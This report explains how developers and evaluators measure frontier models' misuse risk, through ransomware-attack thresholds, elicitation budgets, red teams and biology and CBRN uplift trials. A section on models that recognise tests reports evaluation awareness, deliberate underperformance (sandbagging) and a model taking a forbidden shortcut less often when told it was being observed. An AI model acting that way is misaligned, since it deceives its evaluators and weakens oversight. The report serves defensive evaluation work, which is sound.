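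*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, scores how many stages of an attack a model completes, both with and without login credentials at the start. The evaluators should copy that comparison, since the amateurs may or may not have stolen a password. Booz Allen's overall index averages this score with one for finding flaws in software, so the evaluators should avoid it, because a model could do well on the average while failing at the bottleneck.

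Next, the developer needs a threshold. Suppose it decides to add safeguards if the model could double the group's overall chance of success, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent. If the other steps stay the same, the chance of gaining control would have to rise from 10 to 20 percent. The developer therefore sets the threshold at 20 percent of runs, assuming the exercise is about as hard as the real step. It can check that assumption by having people with the amateurs' skills attempt the exercise without the model, which they should complete about 10 percent of the time. If they succeed 30 percent of the time, the exercise is too easy and the threshold has to change before anyone tests the model.

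The developer also fixes the number of runs in advance. With 30 independent runs and a 95 percent confidence level for each conclusion, the results fall into three ranges:

| Successful runs out of 30 | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The success rate is below 20 percent | Treat the threshold as not reached, if elicitation was adequate |
| 3 to 10 | The rate could be on either side of 20 percent | Treat the threshold as reached, or run a larger test |
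| 11 to 30 | The success rate is above 20 percent | Add safeguards |

The middle range is wide. A model that succeeded in 3 of 30 runs, or 10 percent, would look no better than the amateurs on their own, yet the developer still couldn't rule out a true rate of 20 percent. More runs would narrow the range. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 30 runs would cost about $5,000, so a large developer has little reason to stop at ten.

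GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably cross this threshold if the simulated security staff were slow to react, since it has already beaten a better-protected network with nobody watching. With a few thousand euros, the group could also afford more than a dozen runs at the same cost. For a model this capable, the evaluators would learn more by varying the staff's response time, for example from the next morning to within an hour, to find out how quick the response must be before the model starts to fail.

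## Drawing out what a determined user could obtain

In the ransomware exercise, two or fewer successes in 30 runs put the model below the threshold only if the evaluators drew out its full ability. A run that fails because the model lacks the skill is scored the same as one that fails because the model refused, ran out of computing budget, had no suitable tool, misread a badly written instruction or hit a software fault in the test. A model rarely completes a long attack by accident, so errors in the test mostly understate its ability.

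The European Commission's Code of Practice defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that evaluators can measure the full range of these that people are likely to attain. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet. Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Their elicitation must match what the misusers in the scenario could do. It must also match the products the signatories plan to build, so a company that intends to sell its model inside a programming agent has to test it with equivalent software.

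### Matching the effort to the actor

Common methods, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, include prompts that encourage a model to plan, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. Evaluators can also add a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated steps. Misusers differ in their ability to apply these methods, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the results, and in the computing power they can afford. Evaluators can therefore take most of their settings from the description of the actor:

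| Choice | What it affects | The three amateurs | A well-funded professional team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model can act, see the result and try again | Publicly available security tools and agent programs | Software built for the operation |
| Prompting | How well the model understands and plans the task | Weeks of trial and error, with advice from forums | Specialists who know the model and the target |
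| Computing budget | How long the model can work on one attempt | A few thousand euros in total | Up to a million euros |
| Number of attempts | The chance that at least one succeeds | Dozens to a few hundred | Thousands |
| Further training | Skill at the particular task | Can download a version that someone else trained | Can train an open-weight or stolen model |
| Version without refusals | Whether a low score reflects ability or unwillingness | Use it to test ability, then test safeguards separately | The same |

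Evaluators could easily set the budget too low for the amateurs. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of tests by AISI and Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10, and a maximum of $60, for an AISI run with a budget of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At $10 a run, the group could afford about 300 runs with $3,000. The same money would pay for only 17 runs on a harder target, Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

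Evaluators also need time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. It ran a few tests of the model's ability to do AI research and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR was not testing for misuse and called its assessment preliminary, but an outside team with the same two weeks to test for misuse would have much less time to try prompts and tools than three amateurs with two months.

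### What repeated attempts add

A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.98^5) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 87 percent chance in a hundred. Evaluators who run the task ten times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, and they would need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the model succeeds 4 percent of the time against half of all firms and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 2 percent, and the chance of success against a randomly chosen firm after five attempts is 9 percent, almost the same as before. After a hundred attempts it is only 49 percent, because more attempts don't help against the firms where the model never succeeds. Evaluators can detect this pattern by running the model on several simulated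 networks, but not by running it a hundred times on one.

A person can also learn from each failure and give the model better instructions next time, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Alert defenders have the opposite effect.

The actor must also be able to recognise success. The ransomware group will know whether it controls the network, but a novice who asks a model for laboratory instructions a hundred times may receive two correct answers and not know which they are. If the novice picks an answer at random, the chance of using a correct one is still only 2 percent.

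In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, working mainly at AISI, measured how much feedback matters by letting six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. The models were told either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

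Even the results without feedback overstate how well a user who has to choose one answer would do, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A novice who can't judge the answers may therefore get some help from another model, and evaluators should test for that.

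### How much a weak test can miss

In Project Naptime, an early example from 2024, Google's security researchers tested language models on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that includes finding memory flaws in small programs. Models had previously scored poorly on it. The researchers gave them a debugger, a tool for browsing code, a way to run their own programs, more room to reason and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. Much of the earlier failure had come from the way people ran the test. The programs were tiny and the models are long obsolete, so the scores have no bearing on current risk.

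AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. More recent experiments show that the gain varies greatly by task. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also replaced older parts of each model's working record with summaries so the model could continue for longer. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

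| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

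The estimates of the two large gains are imprecise, because results differed widely between models and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks were already generous, which may explain the small gains there. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times as large. Because gains vary so much between benchmarks, evaluators can't correct a weak test by adding a standard amount to the score.

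Cyber tests are among the most sensitive to token budget. McFadyen and colleagues also examined AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in budget improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

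A limited token budget affects the longest tasks first, and those most resemble a complete attack. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even by models capable of them. The problem is growing because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

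AISI itself sets a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, when it tracks progress on shorter cyber tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI does this to keep results comparable and acknowledges that the limit reduces the models' success. A fixed limit is reasonable for comparing this year's models with last year's, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do something. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, because high budgets help estimate what well-funded actors could obtain and low budgets what those with little money could.

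### Further training and open-weight models

Outsiders can train an open-weight model further, so OpenAI tried to measure what such training could enable before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. These versions still performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

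OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download. Zhang reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well on practical laboratory knowledge, though OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could still add a small amount of new biological capability. The company released the model.

This tests an open-weight model much better than asking the ordinary version dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But the result depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker. Training methods have improved since August 2025 and the parameters remain available, so someone could now obtain more capability from the same model. The comparison with o3 is also only as reliable as OpenAI's rating of o3.

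The three amateurs could not repeat OpenAI's experiment, but they can run a downloaded model, so they could use a version that a more skilled person had trained and shared. For an open-weight model, evaluators should therefore match the skill of the most capable person likely to publish an altered version, even when the criminals in the scenario have little skill.

### Testing ability and safeguards separately

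The public version of a model could score low either because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. The distinction matters if someone later finds a way round the safeguards or the developer relaxes them for trusted customers. The Code therefore requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also requires developers to test how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

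Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer can report the two kinds of result. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Anthropic assessed the risk using Mythos and judged that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It then described Fable's safeguards and reported finding no evidence of a critical way around them. If Anthropic had tested only Fable, readers could not have told how much the model's safety depended on those safeguards.

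Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to decide whether a model needs safeguards. They use red teams, people who try to misuse the protected model, to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. A developer can then combine the results. Suppose the model without refusals raises the amateurs' chance of gaining control of the network from 10 to 60 percent, and safeguards prevent 80 percent of such groups from getting useful help. The average chance is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 percent. That equals the threshold in the ransomware exercise, so the safeguards would have to stop more than 80 percent of groups to keep the chance below it.

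Stopping 80 percent of groups is much harder than blocking 80 percent of requests. Even if a filter blocked 98 percent of harmful requests, a group that tried a hundred times would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming independent attempts. One answer may not be enough to complete an attack, and a developer that monitors its users could close the account long before the hundredth attempt. Evaluators therefore need to test the filter, the monitoring and the response to repeated misuse together. An average across groups may also underestimate the risk if the groups that defeat the safeguards are the ones that use the model most skilfully. Developers present such evidence in structured arguments called safety cases.

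### What expert red teams add

Automated tests are good at counting successes on tasks that someone has already defined, but specialists can explore what the test's designers left out. A virologist can ask a model follow-up questions for several days, notice a small mistake that would ruin an experiment, or see that an incomplete answer supplies the one detail a person would lack. A program that compares answers with a marking key could miss both the mistake and the importance of the detail. In a network test, someone experienced at breaking into networks may see that the model abandoned a promising route because of a trivial fault in its tools, and fix the fault before the next run.

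The Code calls for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It suggests that team members can show competence with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a recognised evaluation method they designed, or three years of relevant work.

Shah and colleagues recommend giving a red team advantages when it tests safeguards, because someone misusing the model may put in far more effort than the team does. These advantages could include full details of the safeguards or a weakened version of them to test. Shah and colleagues also prefer a team that did not help build the safeguards, since it is less likely to share the builders' blind spots.

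Expert testing is expensive and hard to repeat. Specialists may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, and a small team can't produce a reliable success rate. Expert testing may also overstate how much a model helps novices, who often fail to get its best answers. Developers should use experts to find weaknesses in the automated tests and to interpret surprising results, then run the improved tests enough times to get a reliable success rate.

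### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The finding comes from AISI's work on how easily people can oversee AI agents, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

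A model can consider that it might be in a test, then reject the idea or accept it and try just as hard, so the 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 concealed an ability. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 35 percent of Mythos 5.1's. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

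*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line told it that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one exercise. The experiment also measured willingness to cheat, and a model that cheats less under observation doesn't necessarily hide what it can do.

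However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when instructed to. How often they would do so without an instruction is much less certain, but even occasional underperformance would distort a test. Suppose a model would succeed in 20 percent of runs on the ransomware exercise if it always tried, but it holds back in half of them, so its observed success rate falls to 10 percent. The chance of seeing two or fewer successes in 30 runs, which would wrongly put the model below the threshold, rises from 4 to 41 percent. Extra runs would not solve this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the false 10 percent rate.

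A high score is still good evidence of ability, provided the model didn't exploit a fault in the scoring, but a low score now needs support from other evidence. Evaluators can read the transcripts for signs that the model gave up early, remove clues that the network is artificial, and check whether the score changes when they describe the exercise as ordinary work instead of a test. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the model probably had much of the skill already. None of these checks can prove that a model tried its best, so a developer should treat an unexplained low score from a generally capable model as inconclusive.

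### Whether maximum effort describes a real user

Critics object that nobody uses a model the way evaluators do, with refusals removed, expert prompts, a huge budget and sometimes a signal that confirms each success. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* similarly notes that a successful attack shows that a failure is reachable under the tested conditions, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. For questions about frequency, the newsletter recommends methods such as field studies, user testing and incident analysis.

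The objection is correct about estimates of harm. A developer can't forecast harm by multiplying its best laboratory score by the number of criminals. For common misuse such as fraud, what typical users manage to do matters more than what an expert could achieve.

For severe harm, the most capable misuser matters more than the typical one, and a single success may be enough. Methods also spread to less skilled users, as they did after the 2025 espionage campaign. And if a model fails in testing even when given every advantage, the developer has much better reason to believe that a less capable user would fail too.

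Evaluators can answer most of the objection by running the ransomware exercise under two sets of conditions, one matching the amateurs' tools, budget and skill, and the other using the best methods available to the developer. If the model stays below the threshold in both, the developer has a reasonably strong case that this group could not get the help it needs. If the model crosses the threshold only with the best methods, the developer should find out which advantage made the difference, because a better prompt could reach criminal forums within days, while an expensive custom tool might take much longer to spread.

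## Measuring how much the model helps a person

Even when evaluators limit a model to the amateurs' tools and budget, professionals still write the prompts and judge the answers. Three amateurs may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or give up. Researchers can run an uplift trial to find out what such people would achieve. They give the model to some participants but not others, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare how many in each group succeed.

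### How an uplift trial works

The randomized controlled trial comes from medicine, where researchers give a drug to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the design to AI in 33 guidelines. Nobody has yet checked whether following all 33 makes a trial more reliable, but most have a long record in other fields.

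Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the threat actor. In the ransomware case, these are people who can program a little but have never broken into a network. Before forming the groups, they should measure each person's knowledge of the subject and experience with AI, because both probably affect how much a model helps.

Researchers then assign people to groups at random. If participants could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and the effect of their motivation could be mistaken for uplift. The comparison group gets whatever the threat actor would have without the model, and the same time, training and equipment as the model group. Researchers have to enforce the limits on model access, since anyone can open a chatbot in another window. In the main analysis, they count people in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignored the model, because dropping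 them would undo the random assignment.

Researchers choose one main outcome and register it publicly before the trial. If they tested 20 unrelated outcomes instead, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a useless model would have a 64 percent chance of appearing to help on at least one. Participants will know whether they have a model, but the people who score their work should not, because a scorer who expects AI to help may give the same work a higher mark.

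Researchers can express the result as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. If 10 percent of people succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group, is 2.25. The ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare but differ more as it becomes common, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

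### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week for eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

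All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models. After that, 77 of them had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them to assessors, who did not know which participants had a model. The researchers lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have tailored the change to favour either.

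The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result doesn't show that the models gave no help, because it is compatible with models cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

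People with models made more partial progress than those without. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence of an effect than a registered outcome. But it uses much more of the data, and it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models.

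The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements instead of describing them. The trial did not test whether models help people obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

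### How many people a trial needs

Active Site's researchers had expected 18.8 percent of people to finish without a model and 40.4 percent with one. About 75 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Specialists and skilled forecasters also expected far more people to finish than actually did. The researchers calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

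A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317. A slightly more exact version gives 320, more than four times the size of Active Site's groups. The same method gives very different numbers for other cases:

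| Success without and with the model | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 18.8 and 40.4 percent (Active Site's expectation) | 69 |
| 6.6 and 13.2 percent (doubling the observed rate) | 320 |
| 10 and 20 percent (ransomware bottleneck) | 200 |
| 1.8 and 3.6 percent (whole ransomware attack) | 1,270 |
| 10 and 60 percent (very large effect at the bottleneck) | Fewer than 20 |

Testing only the bottleneck reduces the number of participants needed by more than five sixths, which is another reason to identify it before designing a trial. A small trial can also be enough to detect a very large effect.

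For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent because early studies in a young field set precedents. Detecting the doubling from 6.6 percent would then require about 544 people per group instead of 320. The stricter level makes sense for a scientific claim, but it is a poor test for deciding whether to take precautions. With the same number of participants, it reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. Since a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm, a developer should be willing to add safeguards on weaker evidence than a researcher needs to announce a discovery.

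A developer that wants to show a model is safe needs more than a non-significant result, because a trial with very few participants will nearly always produce one. The developer has to state beforehand the most uplift it could accept, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit. Active Site's result would not meet this standard if the limit were less than a doubling.

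### Written questions and models that do better alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift. The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions, while others required writing code or designing a piece of DNA. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They either used several leading models from 2025 or relied on the internet without AI.

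Novices with models had an adjusted accuracy of just over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the comparison group, so they were roughly 3.5 times as accurate. The headline figure is 4.16 times, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is labelled as one for an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

The exception was a virology design task on which people with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. Everyone doing this task received the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. A well-chosen document may sometimes be as useful as a model, but this task is too flawed to establish that.

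Only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background, who did the coding and design tasks, were assigned at random. The other ten answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating cancels out differences between people, but six of the eight problem sets still depended on the same ten participants.

Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that included an expert comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study gave novices ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices. The result is better evidence that the novices could produce good answers than that they had acquired an expert's skill.

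On most of the tests where the researchers could compare the two, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49 percent by itself and assisted novices scored 25 percent. Some novices may have rejected correct advice, and others may have asked poor questions. A developer who assumes that a person with a model always does at least as well as the model alone will therefore overestimate what novices can achieve. But a novice who learns when to trust the model could close much of that gap, even if the model doesn't improve.

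Assisted novices scored 28 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best model alone scored 21 percent. A few participants had found some of the questions posted online, so this advantage is less certain than the others.

### Attack plans and Amazon's decision rule

Amazon used a larger trial to decide whether one of its unreleased models needed more safeguards. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report 527 usable submissions from people with limited scientific training. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants wrote plans for an attack by an invented character with a fixed budget or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

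Amazon measured how much a model helped people to create a plan and to improve an existing one. Some participants spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine but no model, then returned on another day to revise it with the model for four hours. Others worked only on the first day, with or without the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

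Amazon counts uplift as material only if at least one measure improves, such as the accuracy of a production step or its chance of success. The improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures, equal at least 10 percent of the scale's range, and appear both when people create plans and when they revise them. To conclude that the model as a whole crosses the threshold, Amazon also requires expert-level instruction, frequent technical guidance, and plans that experts consider more likely to work than past plots.

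| Domain | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery, and threshold | Estimated chance of mass casualties, and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11 percent; 55 percent | 11 percent; 3 percent |
| Biological | No | 7 percent; 26 percent | 2.6 percent; 4 percent |
| Radiological | Yes | 23 percent; 7 percent | 21 percent; 2 percent |
| Nuclear | No | 8 percent; 17 percent | Not assessed |

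Only the radiological results met every requirement. Amazon added training and filters aimed at the help it had found the model giving, and reports that the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test. A general score for biology or chemistry knowledge might not have led to such a specific improvement.

The rule guards well against false alarms, but it could miss real uplift. A criminal may need help only with creating a plan or only with improving one. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but gave no comparable help with the science, so Amazon recorded no material uplift, even though someone who already had a plan could have benefited.

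Measuring improvement as a share of the scale also hides large changes in small probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the rule requires a gain of 10 percentage points. A model that raised the ransomware group's overall chance of success from 1.8 to 9 percent would fall short of that, even though success would be five times as likely and expected harm five times as high. For rare events, a developer should look at the ratio as well as the difference.

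Requiring significance in two comparisons also makes real effects harder to confirm. Suppose a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement on one measure at the usual 5 percent level. Correcting for 20 measures lowers that chance to about 41 percent, and requiring detection in two independent comparisons lowers it further, to 17 percent. A model that helped on several measures would have more chances to meet this requirement, but one that helped greatly with a single step could easily go undetected.

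Another weakness of the thresholds based on past plots is that they reflect how good the assisted plans are rather than how much the model improved them. They also vary widely between domains. A weapon reached the point of use in 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones. A plan with a 30 percent chance of delivery would therefore be far below the chemical threshold but far above the radiological one.

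The design could instead exaggerate uplift, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Some of the improvement on the second day may have come from four more hours of work. Amazon could have measured this by inviting some of the unassisted participants back without giving them the model. Because the rule is strict about confirming uplift, a result that fails it does little to rule uplift out. A developer should therefore also set a lower bar for taking precautions or running another trial.

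### Why the results differ

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 527 usable submissions from non-experts |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written questions, coding and design | Written attack plans |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Search engine without the model |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of 2025 | One unnamed, unreleased model |
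| Outcome | Finished three core tasks | Correct answers | Experts' ratings |
| Result | 5.2 percent with models, 6.6 percent without | Just over 17 percent with models, about 5 percent without | Material uplift in one of four domains |

The physical work is the most obvious difference. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but still has to learn how to keep cells alive. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies, and recommend reporting results separately for users at each level of expertise.

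Part of the disagreement arises because a ratio depends on how well people do without a model. In Active Site's cell-growing task, models were associated with a gain of 13.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of about 12 points in the Scale AI study. The ratio was only 1.25, because more than half of the people without models succeeded. The Scale AI ratio is large partly because its comparison group got almost everything wrong.

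Both of those trials used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model age can't explain the difference between them. But the age of the models may help explain why earlier studies found so little. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and experts found no significant difference between the plans (p = 0.64). Gupta and colleagues point out that the models dated from the summer of 2023. A 2024 OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4.

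Measured uplift also depends on which outcome a study scores. Amazon's participants produced written work with a much newer model than RAND's, and still showed material uplift in only one domain. An attack plan has many parts, so excellent advice on one of them may barely change an expert's view of the whole, whereas a single fact from the model can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question.

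Participants' skill with AI is harder to assess. Some people in the Scale AI study had experience testing language models, while 40 percent of the Active Site participants who had models never uploaded an image to one. However, the Active Site participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use a model more may not be enough. A trial could measure the effect of skill by first giving some participants several weeks of practice with the models on unrelated problems.

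The laboratory result is a poor guide to the ransomware case, because breaking into a network is digital work and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. The amateurs would mainly need to set up an agent, give it access and recognise when it had gone wrong, which takes some skill, but much less than doing the work by hand.

### Small trials in release decisions

Developers often have only weeks to test a model before release, so they run much smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had eight to ten people per group. People with the model scored 2.53 times as high on a biological planning task as people without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

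With so few participants, one unusually able person could change either ratio considerably, and the gap between the two models could be due to chance. But Anthropic used the evidence to justify more caution, so if the trial overestimated the danger, the result was some unnecessary safeguards. A small trial is easier to defend as evidence for adding safeguards than as evidence for relaxing them.

The company Reflection used a small trial to support the release of Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. None of them had a scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and an expert scored the plans.

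The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support this conclusion, because nobody worked without a model. If the same people would all have scored zero with only a search engine, both models helped slightly. The low scores suggest that most novices could not produce a good plan in five hours with either model, but real attackers would have more time.

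Ten people per group is also too few to rule out a large difference. If nobody succeeded with one model and four out of ten succeeded with the other, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.087 on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups). A non-significant result from such a small study therefore gives little reassurance about a model that the developer cannot withdraw.

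Reflection's trial is still valuable because it used a model released in late 2026, whereas the Active Site and Scale AI trials used models that are now more than a year old. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Developers could shorten this delay by keeping a trial's tasks, scoring and recruitment process ready to reuse, and rerunning the trial whenever a model's test scores rise sharply. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

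### Choosing the baseline

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited", which under its policy means no material increase compared with similar open-weight models. There is a good argument for judging marginal risk in this way. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely hinders them and denies the public its benefits.

The baseline rises with every release, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes the ransomware group 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the best model before it, and a developer adds safeguards only when a model doubles the chance. No model comes close to that threshold, so no developer adds safeguards. But after eight releases, the chance has risen by a factor of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, from 1.8 to 7.7 percent.

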